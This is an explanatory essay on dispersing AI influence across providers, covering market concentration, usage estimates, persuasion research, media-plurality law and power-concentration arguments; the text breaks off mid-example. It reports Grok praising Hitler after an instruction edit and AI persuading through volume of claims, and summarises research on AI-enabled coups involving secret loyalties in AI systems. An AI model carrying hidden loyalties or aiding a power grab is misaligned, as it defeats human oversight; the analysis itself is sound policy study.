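# Dispersing AI influence across many providers: the case for and against

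## What it means to disperse AI influence

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. A few companies run the assistants that most people use: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Dispersing AI influence means deliberately spreading it across several separately controlled companies like these, so that no single company shapes most of what the public hears from AI.

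A case from 2025 shows why someone might want to disperse AI influence. People on the social network X, formerly Twitter, ask Grok thousands of times a day whether a post is true. That year xAI changed Grok's standing instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Within days, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes. By editing the instructions, the company had shaped the answers that everyone got from Grok afterwards, without having to win over users one by one. People noticed this edit because its effects were so obvious. A subtler one, such as a change to how an assistant describes one side of a border dispute, would reach users the same way and could stay in place for months.

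Providers' control over their assistants is real, but it is also crude. The Argument adds that Grok 4 still came out left of centre in tests, slightly further left than Claude in one analysis, in spite of Musk's efforts, and puts this down to the text that all such models learn from. So a definition that turned on intent would miss a good part of the matter. AI influence is the effect of AI systems on what people believe, choose and do, whether or not anyone intends it. A provider is an organisation that controls how a model or assistant behaves and offers it to others. Dispersal is a deliberate policy of spreading AI influence over several independently controlled providers. (Two assistants with one owner count once.)

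One idea people easily confuse with dispersal is decentralised government of AI, which concerns who writes the rules. If OpenAI handed ChatGPT's rules on political questions to an elected assembly of its users, many people would share the power to write those rules, but a single set would still govern the answers all users receive. Conversely, five companies, each controlled by its own founder, would disperse influence without any democracy.

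The other is personalisation, where one provider's assistant gives different answers to different people. Two users may get opposite answers, but the provider decides how to tailor them and can change this for both users overnight. The Argument grants that billions of people can get a few AIs to argue for anything they like, but replies that printing presses also produced very different books while gatekeeping institutions kept control of production.

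### The layers of AI supply

AI reaches a person through several stages of supply, or layers, and different firms can dominate each one.

The bottom layer is the chips and cloud data centres that train and run models. Only the largest companies and states can get the hardware needed for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time), as The Argument points out, although a single workstation can now run older models. The second layer is the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can run by downloading its trained parameters, so people can use it without going through DeepSeek's website, as Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) notes. The third layer is the assistant, which is the model plus instructions, filters and a screen to type into. xAI made its edit to Grok at this layer.

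The next layer is the distribution channel, through which an assistant reaches people. Microsoft builds its assistant, Copilot, into Windows and Office. Google puts short AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results and offers a conversational AI Mode beside them. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described the two as one seamless search experience. The last layer is the sources an assistant draws on, both the text its model learned from and the pages it looks up. The Argument lists Google Patents, Wikipedia, Scribd, *The New York Times* and the PLOS journals as the largest sources in a dataset used to train models from both Google and Meta.

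A policy can disperse one of these layers and leave another unchanged. For example, ten companies could each run an assistant with a tenth of the users, while all renting the same model. A user who switched assistants would get a new name, a new price and perhaps a new tone, but the same model. If the model's maker retrained it to favour one side of a dispute, all ten assistants would start to favour that side. Each company could add instructions to counter the change, but only if it noticed. Models can also be dispersed while access to them is concentrated. An aggregator such as Poe offers several companies' models in one place, which puts the aggregator's owner, rather than a single model-maker, in a position to influence all its users. Or five companies might each build their own model and assistant, but one phone maker might decide which assistant opens when the phone's owner presses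 a button.

Even five models from five companies may give much the same answers, and whether they do has to be measured. Before any measurement starts, a proposal to "have more providers" needs to specify which layer it means. For influence on belief, the obvious candidates are the model, the assistant and the channel. A cloud company has serious power because it can cut an assistant off, but it does not ordinarily write the answers.

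### Policies, from the mildest to the strongest

Dispersal policies differ in how far they override what users and firms would otherwise choose.

The mildest form of dispersal removes barriers to using other providers. A government might ban contracts that make one assistant exclusive on a phone, or require providers to let people take their chat history with them when they leave. Such a policy succeeds even if everyone stays with the market leader, because its only purpose is to let people choose.

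Guaranteed access goes further because it places a duty on whoever owns a channel. A phone maker would have to let rival assistants use the same system functions as its own assistant, such as the microphone button or the ability to read what is on the screen. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already provides for orders requiring this kind of interoperability. Users still choose freely, but the channel's owner no longer controls which assistants they can choose from.

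Requiring buyers to use several suppliers is a different sort of instrument because it guarantees part of the result. A ministry or a school system might have to hold contracts with at least two independent providers. The smaller provider would then have an income even if households didn't change which provider they used. Whether the requirement achieves much again depends on the layer it applies to, because a carelessly written rule would let a buyer comply by using two assistants built on the same model.

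A share cap would bar any provider from serving more than, for example, 40% of the market. Media ownership law supplies precedents, but an assistant grows mostly by attracting users, so it is unclear how a popular one should stay under the cap. Its provider could turn away new users or limit how much each user may ask, but either would annoy people who chose the product because they liked it.

Break-up is the strongest measure. A court or legislature could split a company between layers, such as by separating a search engine from an assistant, or could divide a single assistant business into two competitors. Those two competitors would start with identical copies of the same model, so even though ownership had been dispersed, their answers would begin to differ only as each company retrained its copy.

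Governments can make dispersal possible by removing barriers and guaranteeing access, or impose some of it through supplier duties, caps and break-ups. Much of the disagreement over the strategy is about which of these they should aim for.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A hypothetical market with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% has an HHI of 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. Five equal firms give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a single firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

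Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. For the 60/20/10/10 market, that number is about 2.4, so although the market has four firms, its concentration is closer to that of a market with two equal firms.

Because the HHI squares each firm's share, the leader accounts for 3,600 of the 4,200 points. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise by only 200. If the leader instead lost ten points, five to each of the small firms, the shares would be 50, 20, 15 and 15 and the index would drop to 3,350. The HHI therefore tracks dominance well but is a poor guide to whether small alternatives survive, which may matter a great deal if the leader's assistant goes wrong. It also applies to only one layer at a time, so the ten equal assistants on one model score 1,000 at the assistant layer and 10,000 at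 the model layer.

The index can be calculated from different kinds of shares, and it is hard to choose which kind to use for influence. A user share is the fraction of users that an assistant reaches. An attention share is the part of people's total information intake that comes from one source. One assistant can have far more users than another but a smaller attention share. In a hypothetical population where each person spends an average of 300 minutes a day taking in information, assistant A reaches 80% of people for 10 minutes each. That averages 8 minutes per person across the population, an attention share of 2.7%. Assistant B reaches only 10% of people, but for two hours each, which averages 12 minutes per person, an attention share of 4%.

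Real data show a similar gap between how many people use a service and how much they rely on it. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 99% of respondents used a Google service and 97% used a Meta service within a single month, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom finds Google and Meta dominate UK online time*. Yet the services of Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together take a little over half of the time people spend online, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2025). The gap is proportionally wider for chatbots and news. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a multi-country survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news each week and 1% called AI their main source of news. Growth is also uneven. Press Gazette (2026), drawing on the same institute's research, reports that chatbot use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

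Attention shares track influence more closely than user counts do, and media economists have built a concentration index on them, but measuring attention in minutes understates an assistant's influence. A short AI answer can replace several minutes of reading. The Argument cites a Pew Research Center study of March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appeared. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so the assistant also affects how much those people trust what they read elsewhere.

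### Who uses which assistant in late 2026

No official body publishes a market share for assistants worldwide. What exists is a set of commercial estimates that count different things.

Similarweb, a web-analytics firm, estimates visits to each assistant's website, and Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) converts those estimates into shares for seven assistants. The marketing agency Graphite adds mobile app sessions to Similarweb's web visits for six assistants, and its full breakdown appears in the Russian-language *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Graphite omits desktop apps, and Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) notes that it sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers. Graphite also counts referrals, which are clicks from an assistant to another website,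 across 43,000 large sites. The analytics company Statcounter publishes its own referral figures in *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026). IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics* gives an estimate of time spent using AI in the UK.

| Measure | Place and period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits (Momentic) | World, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 |
| Web visits (Momentic) | US, October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 4,460 |
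| Web visits (Momentic) | UK, September 2026 | 68.2% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 5,030 |
| Web and mobile-app sessions (Graphite) | World, July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | 6,720 |
| Referrals (Search Engine Journal, from Graphite) | World, July 2026 | 60% | 14% | 10% | – |
| Referrals (Statcounter) | World, April 2026 | 76.85% | 9% | – | – |
| Time spent on AI tools (IAB UK) | UK, January 2026 | 76% | – | – | – |

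The HHI values are calculated from the published shares of the six or seven assistants each count includes. All are far above 1,800. Worldwide, the web count corresponds to about 2.5 equal firms and the session count to about 1.5, a difference that would matter to a regulator. A 20% cap would constrain Google on the web count, but Google would be well below the cap on the session count.

Most of the gap comes from phones. Infobae reports that Similarweb recorded about 5.9 billion visits to ChatGPT's website in September. Graphite put ChatGPT's web and app sessions that month at 61.35 billion. If visits and sessions are roughly comparable, a web-only count includes about a tenth of ChatGPT's use.

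Graphite's figure for Gemini looks too low, though. Five per cent of 76 billion monthly sessions is about 3.8 billion, and Gemini had 2.6 billion web visits in September, which leaves about 1.2 billion sessions a month for the app. The Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reports that Google says the app has reached a billion users. About one app session per user per month is hard to believe. More likely, the count misses much of what people do with Gemini inside Android and Google's other apps, and true concentration is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

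Both series show ChatGPT's share falling. On the web, the HHI for the seven assistants was about 6,040 in February 2025, when ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits. Momentic attributes the fall through May 2026 to Gemini and Claude growing while ChatGPT stayed flat, though ChatGPT has since regained about three points. Graphite's growth rates imply that ChatGPT's share of sessions fell from about 89% to 81% in a year. Citing app data from Apptopia, Fortune (2026) reported early in the year that Gemini had 25.2% of the app market and Grok 15.2%, whereas Grok has 1.9% in both of the worldwide counts above. Similarweb's analysts concede in *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) that no single market-share number fits the evidence.

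The companies' own user totals can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google's July figure for the Gemini app, in The Decoder (2026), was 950 million monthly users, which includes people who opened the app only once that month. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which surveyed people in six countries, found that 22% had used ChatGPT in the past week, well ahead of any other tool, but that many users of the popular systems turn to them monthly or less. In the UK, 54% of adults now use AI tools of some kind, according to Ofcom research reported by IBC.

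The counts in the table cover chatbots, and their largest omission is search. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) distinguishes chatbots, which people go to, from AI summaries on a search results page. Google's AI Mode alone has more than a billion monthly users, according to company figures reported in The Decoder, and Graphite finds AI Overviews on 62% of US searches. Ofcom (2025) observed that in most cases people do not seek these summaries out but find that their search service now includes them. Including search would move Google much closer to OpenAI and might put it ahead. It would also add many people who never chose an AI provider and whom a policy for chatbots alone would not reach.

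## The pluralism case: no single provider should shape public opinion

Concentration among assistants would matter little to democracy if assistants had no effect on what people think. Pluralists, who want public debate to draw on many independent voices, believe the effect is real and that no provider should hold too much of it, however well that provider behaves. Their argument has four steps:

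1. Assistants change what people believe.
2. Providers can steer those changes on purpose, and assistants can also slant their answers without anyone intending it.
3. Great influence over public opinion is dangerous even if its holder never abuses it.
4. So the law should limit any one provider's share of influence in advance, without waiting for abuse.

Most writers on AI and pluralism defend only some of these steps. The last step has fewer defenders than one might expect from the first three.

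### Do assistants change beliefs?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the position again. The persuader was either a human or one of several models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference between its participants' ratings and the control group's.

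The researchers recruited skilled people to compete with the AI and helped many of them prepare. They picked 87 of the persuaders through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. Another 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 similar conversations. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

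| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Conversations with an AI, which typically lasted 14 minutes, moved people by about 13 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

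The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of having been lied to had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong. This suggests that an audience won't reliably correct for a slanted assistant, which supports the pluralist argument.

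Most of the effect fades, though. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

A bigger problem with using this evidence for the pluralist case is that the researchers told the models to persuade. ChatGPT has no such instructions when someone asks it to explain a pension reform, and it may well give a fairly balanced answer. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Küsters, 2025), a paper for the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank based in Germany, cites experiments that are a better guide to influence without a persuader. In those experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete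 tool. When its suggestions leaned one way, the writers' stated attitudes moved the same way, and warning them about the bias did not help.

AI's capacity to change beliefs is well established, but the effect of everyday use is much less so. A lasting shift of two points from one conversation is small, but people talk to assistants every week, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. They offer this as a reason not to overrate AI persuasion. For pluralists, it is also a reason to watch the size of a provider's audience, which they want to limit.

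### Slant by design and by accident

xAI's edit to Grok in 2025 showed that a provider can steer its assistant on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a less visible way to do this, in which a provider could decide which positions its models will argue for. Even if two rival campaigns had equal access to the same model, the company that built it could still favor one of them.

Unintended slant is harder to identify. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, call it communication bias, meaning that a model's output expresses, amplifies or systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives in a way that can affect users' beliefs and, through them, public debate. They distinguish it from data bias, a skew in the training text that is only one possible cause, and from automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.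 An answer can have communication bias even if every sentence in it is true, for example if an assistant asked about rent control always gives four arguments against it and one in favour.

Küsters traces the slant to three causes. First, the training text over-represents English and Western sources. Second, filters and standing instructions change the model's answers. DeepSeek's R1 model gave a nuanced reply about Taiwan's statehood when run on a laptop, a vaguer one in DeepSeek's own app, and an empty one through a third party's service. Third, answers depend on the wording and language of the question. German researchers found that one of Meta's Llama models leaned towards left-of-centre parties when they questioned it in German but tended to stay neutral in English, a difference Meta probably didn't intend.

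The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts duties on the companies that build and use them. Kuenzler and Schmid think it addresses communication bias only incidentally. Its rules on training data cover bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and an assistant that leans slightly towards one party does not obviously do any of these. Publishing a summary of the training data does not change the assistant's answers. The Act's strongest duties apply before release, and afterwards most of the monitoring falls to the provider itself. The Act does class AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but general assistants are not intended for that. The EU's Digital Services Act covers effects on elections and civic debate more directly, but its strict duties apply only to platforms and search engines with over 45 million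 monthly users in the EU. Kuenzler and Schmid judged in 2025 that most generative AI products would fall outside those categories.

Kuenzler and Schmid are wary of rules against slanted answers because someone would have to decide what a balanced answer is, and governments could pressure that person or body to favour their own side. This is probably the strongest reason for pluralists to regulate how many providers there are rather than what each one says.

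Kuenzler and Schmid want more competition and more say for users in how models are built, but they do not propose a limit on the size of any provider's audience.

That solution also assumes that the providers' slants differ. If the slant comes from text that every model learns from, or from the same few news sites that every assistant cites, five providers may all repeat it.

### Why fear influence that nobody has abused?

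The idea that providers' power to slant opinion is dangerous even if they never use it has a long history in ordoliberalism, a school of economic thought from 1930s Freiburg, Germany. Ordoliberals believe in free markets but think the state must set rules to stop any private firm from dominating them. Küsters explains that this school considers dispersing power a constitutional necessity, on a par with the separation of powers in government. Its founders particularly feared private middlemen who combine economic power with the power to set norms.

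Küsters argues that assistants fit this description. A traditional search engine showed ten links for the reader to choose from, whereas an assistant finds the sources, ranks them and phrases the conclusion in a single hidden process, and typically gives one answer. Its provider also learns from each conversation, which improves the model and draws in more users. A firm with a modest share of advertising revenue could still influence people as they decide what to buy or whom to vote for, so Küsters wants competition authorities to develop measures of influence over opinion to use alongside market share. He finds some support in recent cases. In 2022 the EU's General Court, ruling on Google's conduct with Android, linked people's access to several sources of information with plurality in a democratic society. In 2025 the Dutch competition authority let DPG Media take over the broadcaster RTL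 Nederland only on conditions that included independent foundations to protect the newsrooms.

Küsters's remedies fit his diagnosis less well. He suggests tougher enforcement, public money for European open models, and citizens' assemblies that could choose the values developers build into frontier models. If every provider trained its model towards the same approved values, the public would hear less variety even if the models had many different owners. Küsters also concedes that DeepSeek and other open models have made OpenAI's position look much less secure than it did two years earlier.

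The simplest argument for worrying about unused influence is practical. An article on measuring media power published by the World Economic Forum (2014) observes that regulators can hardly know in advance what a media owner wants or how the audience will react. It proposes that they estimate the most damage an owner could do and regulate on that basis. Bank supervisors reason similarly when they require a healthy bank to hold capital against a crisis that may never come.

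If the premise that great influence is dangerous were taken literally, anything popular would be a threat, including the BBC. British regulators did not read it that way. When the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed a media merger in 2017, it ranked news organisations by their share of the public's attention, and the BBC came first. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, the CMA noted that the BBC's funding and governance put special constraints on it to be impartial. If those constraints are a fair reason to worry less about the BBC, an AI company with equally firm constraints could ask for the same treatment. The premise would then be that great influence is dangerous unless something credible prevents its abuse, which is weaker than what pluralists usually claim but easier to defend.

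### How much could one provider swing? Prat's index

In *Media Power* (2015), the economist Andrea Prat defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose a candidate they would have rejected if reporting had been unbiased. Prat measures the maximum damage an organisation could do by the largest lead it could overturn.

The measure is based on attention shares, which Prat calculates for each person and then averages. His essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why this order matters, using an imaginary country of 20 million people where two television channels have equal ratings, with 10 million viewers each. The first channel's viewers get no news elsewhere, so it has all the attention of half the country, a share of 50%. Half of the second channel's viewers also use one other source and the rest use three others, so its share is only 18.75%.

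The derivation of the index is short. Suppose that under fair reporting candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote, which is more than half. An owner with attention share *a* wants candidate A to win and publishes only news that favours A. In the simplest version of the model, each voter remembers one news item, takes it at face value and votes accordingly. A fraction *a* of voters remember an item from the owner and vote for A. The remaining 1 − *a* vote as they would have done anyway, so B's total is

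(1 − *a*) × *s*.

The owner succeeds as long as this is no more than one half. The strongest opponent that the owner can still hold to a tie therefore has *s* = 1 / (2(1 − *a*)). In a fair election that opponent's lead would have been *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Putting in the value of *s* gives

1 / (1 − *a*) − 1 = *a* / (1 − *a*).

A lead cannot exceed 100 points, so Prat caps the index at 1, which it reaches when *a* is one half. The journal version, *Media Power* (Prat 2018), keeps this definition of power and again derives an upper bound over a range of assumptions about voters' beliefs and attention. *Where Do People Get Their News?* (Kennedy and Prat 2019) uses *a* / (1 − *a*) as the basic form of the index.

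For an assistant with 20% of attention, the index is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The assistant could overturn a 25-point lead, because a candidate who would have won by 62.5% to 37.5% ends up with 0.8 × 62.5 = 50%. For an assistant with 60%, the formula gives 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1. Even if every voter would have preferred B, B would get only 40% of the vote. The index also rises faster than attention does, going from 0.25 to 0.67 when the share doubles from 20% to 40%.

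These figures depend on the very pessimistic assumptions that the owner cares only about the election, no other outlet pushes back, and voters neither see through the bias nor switch to another source. Prat acknowledges this. When he fitted the model to existing research on how much Fox News and newspapers had changed votes, it implied that 91% of voters were immune to manipulation. A rough correction is to count only the other 9% of the owner's audience, replacing *a* with 0.09*a*. The assistant with 20% of attention could then overturn a lead of about 1.8 points, and the one with 60% a lead of about 5.7. These leads are much smaller, but both still exceed the popular-vote margin of about 1.5 points in the 2024 US presidential election.

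(The estimate of 9% comes from television and newspapers, which don't answer back. Given how the AI models performed against the debaters, the figure for assistants could be higher.)

The formula uses a provider's share of all the political information that people take in, so ChatGPT's share of assistant use, somewhere between 57% and 81%, is the wrong figure to put into it. Only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey called AI their main source of news, and an attention share of 1% gives an index of about one point even if every voter is gullible. The true share must be higher, since people also use assistants alongside other sources, and Google's would rise a good deal if it included AI answers in search. But a cap of 20% or 30% of attention would probably not affect any assistant today. It would be a precaution in case people come to get much more of their political information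 from AI.

### Limits in advance: what media law does

Several democracies have limited media power in advance. Their rules differ a lot in method, and Germany's come closest to a cap on influence.

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020, an agreement among the German states, lets a company run as many national television channels as it likes unless doing so gives it dominant power over opinion. The treaty presumes such power when the company's channels reach an average of 30% of viewers over a year, or 25% if the company is also dominant in a related media market. A commission called KEK assesses whether a company has this power. The rule is meant to prevent such power from forming. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1981 that lawmakers must act early, because power over opinion is very hard to undo once it has built up.

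The problem is that the test starts from television. In 2006 KEK blocked the publisher Axel Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. The broadcaster's channels had less than a quarter of viewers, but KEK converted the reach of Springer's newspapers, including the tabloid *Bild*, into extra television audience. The courts later ruled that KEK had overstepped. KEK has long called for a law that looks at the whole market for opinion, including online services. Under the 2020 treaty, an assistant that half the country consulted every day would have no television audience. The treaty sets transparency and non-discrimination duties for search engines and similar services, but these duties cover how the services treat other people's journalism and don't limit their size.

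**United Kingdom.** Britain has no fixed threshold. When a media merger raises concerns, a minister can ask Ofcom and the CMA whether enough different people would still control the media that serve each audience. In 2017, the CMA reviewed a bid by Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox for the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission had already cleared the bid, seeing no threat to competition. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the CMA looked instead at shares of the public's attention to news. Sky had about 6% and Murdoch's News Corp about 3%, and together they would have become the third-largest source. The CMA recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News. Fox never completed the purchase, and Comcast bought Sky.

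A combined share of around 10%, which worried British regulators, has a Prat index of 0.11. Germany's 30% threshold, if it applied to attention, would correspond to an index of 0.43. The British test is much more sensitive, but it applies only to mergers. It could stop OpenAI from buying a national newspaper, but it could do nothing about the audience ChatGPT has gained without a merger.

American rules limited how many broadcast stations one company could own, and for decades barred it from owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to measure concentration across all media with a Diversity Index. The index gave every outlet of the same type in a city equal weight, so in New York the *Staten Island Advance* counted for as much as *The New York Times*. A federal appeals court rejected the index. The FCC later decided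 that the rules on owning newspapers and stations together were no longer needed because people had so many other sources, and in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously let it repeal them. The remaining ownership limits apply to broadcasters. Even before the repeal, Prat noted that the FCC's rules would not have stopped Facebook from buying Fox News.

None of these three systems limits the audience of an AI assistant today. They do show that democracies commonly limit media power in advance, though most of the limits apply to what a company buys or which licences it holds, and very few apply to the audience it gains because people choose it.

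### Scarce spectrum and free speech

American courts upheld broadcast ownership rules for a reason that does not apply to AI. Broadcast frequencies are limited, and a station that uses one keeps others off it. In *Red Lion* (1969) and again in 1978, when it upheld the ban on owning a newspaper and a station together, the Supreme Court relied on this scarcity to allow rules that it would not have accepted for newspapers alone. AI assistants do not use broadcast frequencies, and ChatGPT's popularity does not prevent others from launching rivals, as DeepSeek did.

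Pluralists can answer that scarcity was never the only reason. The German court said in 1981 that lawmakers would have to protect plurality even if frequencies became abundant. The United States has also tried an audience cap where frequencies were not scarce. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit how many of the country's subscribers one cable company could serve, out of concern that a few companies would control which channels people could watch. The FCC chose 30%. A federal appeals court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in 2000, but rejected the 30% figure in 2001 and again in 2009. Both times the FCC had not produced good enough evidence for that number, and in 2009 it had also failed to take proper account of competition from satellite television.

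A 30% cap on assistants would face the same difficulty. Its defenders would need to show why 30% is the dangerous level, while ChatGPT's share falls and its rivals grow. Prat's index could help justify the threshold, but it measures the maximum harm under pessimistic assumptions, and a court might reasonably ask for an estimate of the likely harm.

The free-speech objection would apply even with perfect evidence. A cap on a speaker's audience stops willing listeners from hearing a willing speaker. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to make others relatively louder, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it said that a state may not interfere with private speech to bring about its own idea of a better balance. Whether an assistant's answers count as its provider's speech is unsettled. But users have an interest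 in receiving information whoever the speaker is, and a cap would directly restrict their access to it. Someone turned away from ChatGPT because it had reached its cap would lose their preferred source and might pick a replacement that shares their politics.

A reasonable reply is that rules about ownership and access do not depend on what anyone says, so they are easier to justify than rules about content. In 1945 the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to the Associated Press and held that freedom of the press does not protect private efforts to suppress that freedom. This reply supports blocking a merger between two large providers, or requiring a phone company to allow rival assistants, since neither takes an assistant away from anyone who wants it. But it does little to justify capping an audience that a provider has won fairly.

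German law offers a solution to this problem that pluralists could borrow. A broadcaster that crosses the threshold can sell holdings or give airtime to independent producers whose programmes it does not control, rather than turn viewers away. Similarly, a dominant assistant might have to offer a second answer on contested political questions, from a provider that it does not own or choose. Users could then keep the assistant they prefer without relying on its provider alone for answers to those questions.

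## The power case: no one should control what everyone depends on

Some supporters of dispersal worry less about slanted answers than about one organisation controlling an AI system that everyone depends on. An organisation that runs the only capable system can withhold it from people it dislikes or use it against its opponents, and a government that seizes the organisation can do the same. Perfectly balanced answers would not prevent this or help a hospital whose only AI supplier had cut it off. The worry applies mostly to models and the cloud computing they run on, because whoever controls those can stop every assistant built on top of them.

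### One AGI project or several

The most careful version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Some people want Western countries to merge their AGI development into a single project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which studies advanced AI, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare that plan with keeping several projects. They think a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies and might or might not make models harder to steal, but they base their conclusion on how much power it would concentrate.

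The merged project would have more money, chips and staff than any one project has now. It would also lose its best-qualified critics, rival developers, who understand frontier models well enough to notice when a competitor is hiding something and have a commercial reason to expose it.

People outside the project would lose access too. A company with competitors sells its best system because otherwise someone else will sell theirs, but a single project could keep its best system to itself. This might be only a nuisance with today's chatbots, but Hadshar and Davidson have much more powerful systems in mind, and people without them would have far less control over their own lives.

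A single project would probably also grow closer to the US government, because the president has limited time and can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project and the government would then be less independent of each other and so less able to keep each other in check, even though closer contact sounds like better supervision.

The worst outcome would be a coup. People who seize power normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could do these people's jobs. It warns about AI workers that obey one leader, secret loyalties built into systems that others rely on, and a small group having sole access to the capabilities a coup would need. Having competing providers reduces some of these risks. As the 2024 note points out, a single project could more easily keep its best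 systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty. Competition helps less against a head of state who openly orders obedient military AI, because any of the providers could supply it.

The note also considers whether a single project could be made safe. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than competition. A company with rivals must keep selling to survive, but a rule requiring a single project to sell lasts only as long as whoever has power over the project chooses to keep it.

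They think centralising is "probably net bad", but are very unsure. They may be wrong about security, if only a single project could protect its models from theft, or about racing, if regulation fails to restrain it. Someone might also design better safeguards for a single project than any they have seen. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and acknowledge that a higher figure could change their conclusion. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

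The power argument is a reason not to go from several frontier developers to one, but it gives little reason to prefer ten to five. It also doesn't apply directly to the market for assistants, because Western AGI development could stay split among five developers even if 90% of the public used ChatGPT.

### The price of everyone's silence

How many independent organisations are enough? An economic model of the press gives a way to think about this. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, studied how a government can control the news without censorship, by buying off the owners. (This is the same Andrea Prat who devised the index of media power.)

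In the model, a bad politician is in office and every news outlet can prove it. The politician privately offers each outlet something to keep quiet, such as cash or a helpful regulation. Outlets that publish the story split the audience, and outlets that stay silent earn nothing from it. If even one outlet publishes, voters learn the truth and remove the politician.

Let *a* be the revenue the story would bring an outlet that had the whole audience, and *n* the number of outlets. If they all published, each would earn *a*/*n*, so a payment of *a*/*n* might seem enough to buy an outlet's silence. It isn't enough, because an outlet that expects all the others to stay silent could publish alone and earn the whole of *a*. The politician therefore has to give every outlet *a*. Getting a pound's worth of benefit to an outlet costs the politician τ pounds, where τ is a transaction cost that reflects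 legal limits and the risk of exposure. The total bill is

*n* × τ × *a*.

The politician pays only if staying in office is worth at least that much. If staying in office is worth *r*, the press remains free when *n* is greater than *r* / (τ*a*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the story is worth £10 million, delivering £1 costs the politician £1.50, and staying in office is worth £50 million.

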